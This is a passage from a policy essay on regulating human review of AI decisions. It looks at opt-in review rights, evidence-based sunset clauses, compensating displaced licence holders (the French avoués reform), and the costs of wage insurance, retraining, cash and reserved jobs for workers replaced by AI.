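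Giving people the right to ask for human review costs less than reviewing every case, because most people don't use it. If 5% of customers asked for a $25 review, offering it free would add $1.25 to the average cost of a case. Charging the people who ask would be cheaper for everyone else but would discourage poor people from asking. Version 2.0 of the Cicero act takes this approach for AI working under supervision, since it requires that patients be told human review "may incur additional costs or time". A compromise is to charge a small fee and refund it if the reviewer changes the decision.

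Many people never notice a mistake, so this right needs sampling alongside it, but it does produce evidence. Lovén would treat the number of people who choose a human-only track as a measure of how much delegation to AI a community accepts. It would also work as a permanent removal test, at least for the half of the test that concerns demand.

### Rules that expire unless evidence renews them

A legislature can give a rule an end date, so that its supporters have to show why it should continue. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends end dates and compulsory periodic reviews for future AI regulation. It also recommends that agencies replace rules that assume a human operator with performance standards. A standard for a car, for example, would require it to keep its lane and avoid obstacles rather than have a steering wheel and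 a licensed driver.

An end date does not guarantee a serious review. Colorado passed a general "sunset" law in 1976 and many other states followed, but legislatures renewed most of their licensing boards, sometimes against the advice of their own reviewers. Legislators hear from the profession at every renewal but rarely from its customers.

The main example from the International Center for Law & Economics has the same weakness. In 2004 Congress temporarily barred the aviation regulator from setting most safety rules for passengers on commercial spaceflights, so that the regulator could first learn from experience. Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently to 2028. The centre credits the policy with enabling reusable rockets and private space stations. This overstates the policy's effect, because most commercial launches carry satellites or cargo and the ban concerned people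 on board.

A better clause would state in advance what evidence would end the requirement. A compulsory review could lapse after independent audits put the software's error rate below 0.5% two years in a row, unless the regulator showed that reviewers still prevented more harm than they cost. The requirement would return if a later audit found the rate above 1%. Legislators would then argue about the threshold only once, before anyone knew whom it would favour.

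Such a clause needs places where the rule does not apply, because a rule that binds everyone produces no evidence about what happens without it. Waivers can supply that evidence if regulators decide on them promptly. General Motors asked in January 2018 for exemptions from vehicle standards for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to seek public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020, still without a decision.

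### Paying incumbents to give up a rule

People who paid for their licences would lose that money in a repeal, so even good evidence may not persuade them. Tullock called this problem the transitional gains trap. Buying them out can remove their reason to resist.

Until 2012, most people with a civil case in a French appeal court needed a lawyer called an *avoué* to handle the procedure, usually in addition to the *avocat* who argued the case. There were just over 400 *avoués*, and they could sell their posts to their successors. A law of January 2011 merged them into the much larger profession of *avocats* and compensated them for the value of their posts. The money came from a €150 charge on parties to an appeal, which France later raised to €225 and extended to the end of 2026.

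The reform achieved its main aim. Appellants still need a lawyer but no longer need two, and the work is open to tens of thousands of *avocats*. How much appellants saved is harder to tell, because *avocats* set their own fees. Many of the *avoués*' employees lost their jobs and received severance pay from the compensation fund. The Constitutional Council struck out extra payments for damage to the *avoués*' careers, reasoning that such losses were uncertain because the *avoués* could carry on as *avocats*.

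A similar charge would work in the market with 100 licensed reviewers. If the state opened review to everyone competent and added a levy of $160 a case, the price would fall from $240 to $186, and buyers would purchase 4,280 cases a day instead of 3,200. The levy would raise $684,800 a day, equal to the rent the licensed reviewers would lose. Buyers would be better off from the first day, and much better off once the levy ended. If the state compensated the licensed reviewers for only 55% of that rent, a $60 levy would be enough.

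If a government compensates a profession for repealing its restrictions, other professions could come to expect the same and lobby harder for new restrictions. The government can reduce this risk by compensating people for what they paid to enter the profession, not for the future income they hoped for, and by stating in each new licensing law that it will not pay compensation if the law is repealed.

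### Protecting incomes directly

Reserving jobs is an expensive way to protect workers' incomes. In the worked example, AI replaced about 1,200 assistants who each earned $400 a day. Suppose they all find other jobs that pay a quarter less, that the review has no benefit, and that a levy on each case pays for any help.

| Measure | Who benefits | Price of a case | Value lost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
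| Wage insurance covering half the lost pay | Assistants who take a worse-paid job | About $9 | About $600 |
| Retraining at $20,000 each, spread over a year | Assistants whom the course helps | About $13 | About $97,500, less any gain in skills |
| Cash equal to all the lost pay | All 1,200 assistants, working or not | About $17 | About $2,400 |
| Review reserved for 100 licence holders | The 100 reviewers | $240 | $651,210 |

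The first three rows leave out any work that people give up because of the payments. Even if including it made the losses from wage insurance and cash many times larger, they would still be far smaller than the loss from reserved jobs.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes one that pays less. The American programme for workers hurt by trade paid people aged 50 and over half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, so the programme may have paid for itself. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s found much smaller effects. Neither scheme helps someone who can't find any job, which could be common if AI replaces many occupations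 at once.

Retraining has the most uneven record. Large general programmes have often produced small gains or none. Programmes that train people for specific jobs with local employers have done better, raising earnings by more than a tenth in several randomised trials. But these programmes selected their applicants carefully, and many trainees were young people on low incomes, so the results may not apply to a 55-year-old paralegal. Training for a job that AI soon takes over would also waste money and the trainee's time.

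Cash reaches everyone, including people who never work again. It costs more because it also goes to people who would have managed without it, and some recipients work less. An American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Cash can't replace the status and company that some people get from a job, but a licence provides these only to its holders.

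Reserving jobs by law still has one political advantage over wage insurance, training and cash. Legislators have to defend spending on those three in a budget every year, whereas buyers pay the $240 price one case at a time and may never learn that a law is the cause.
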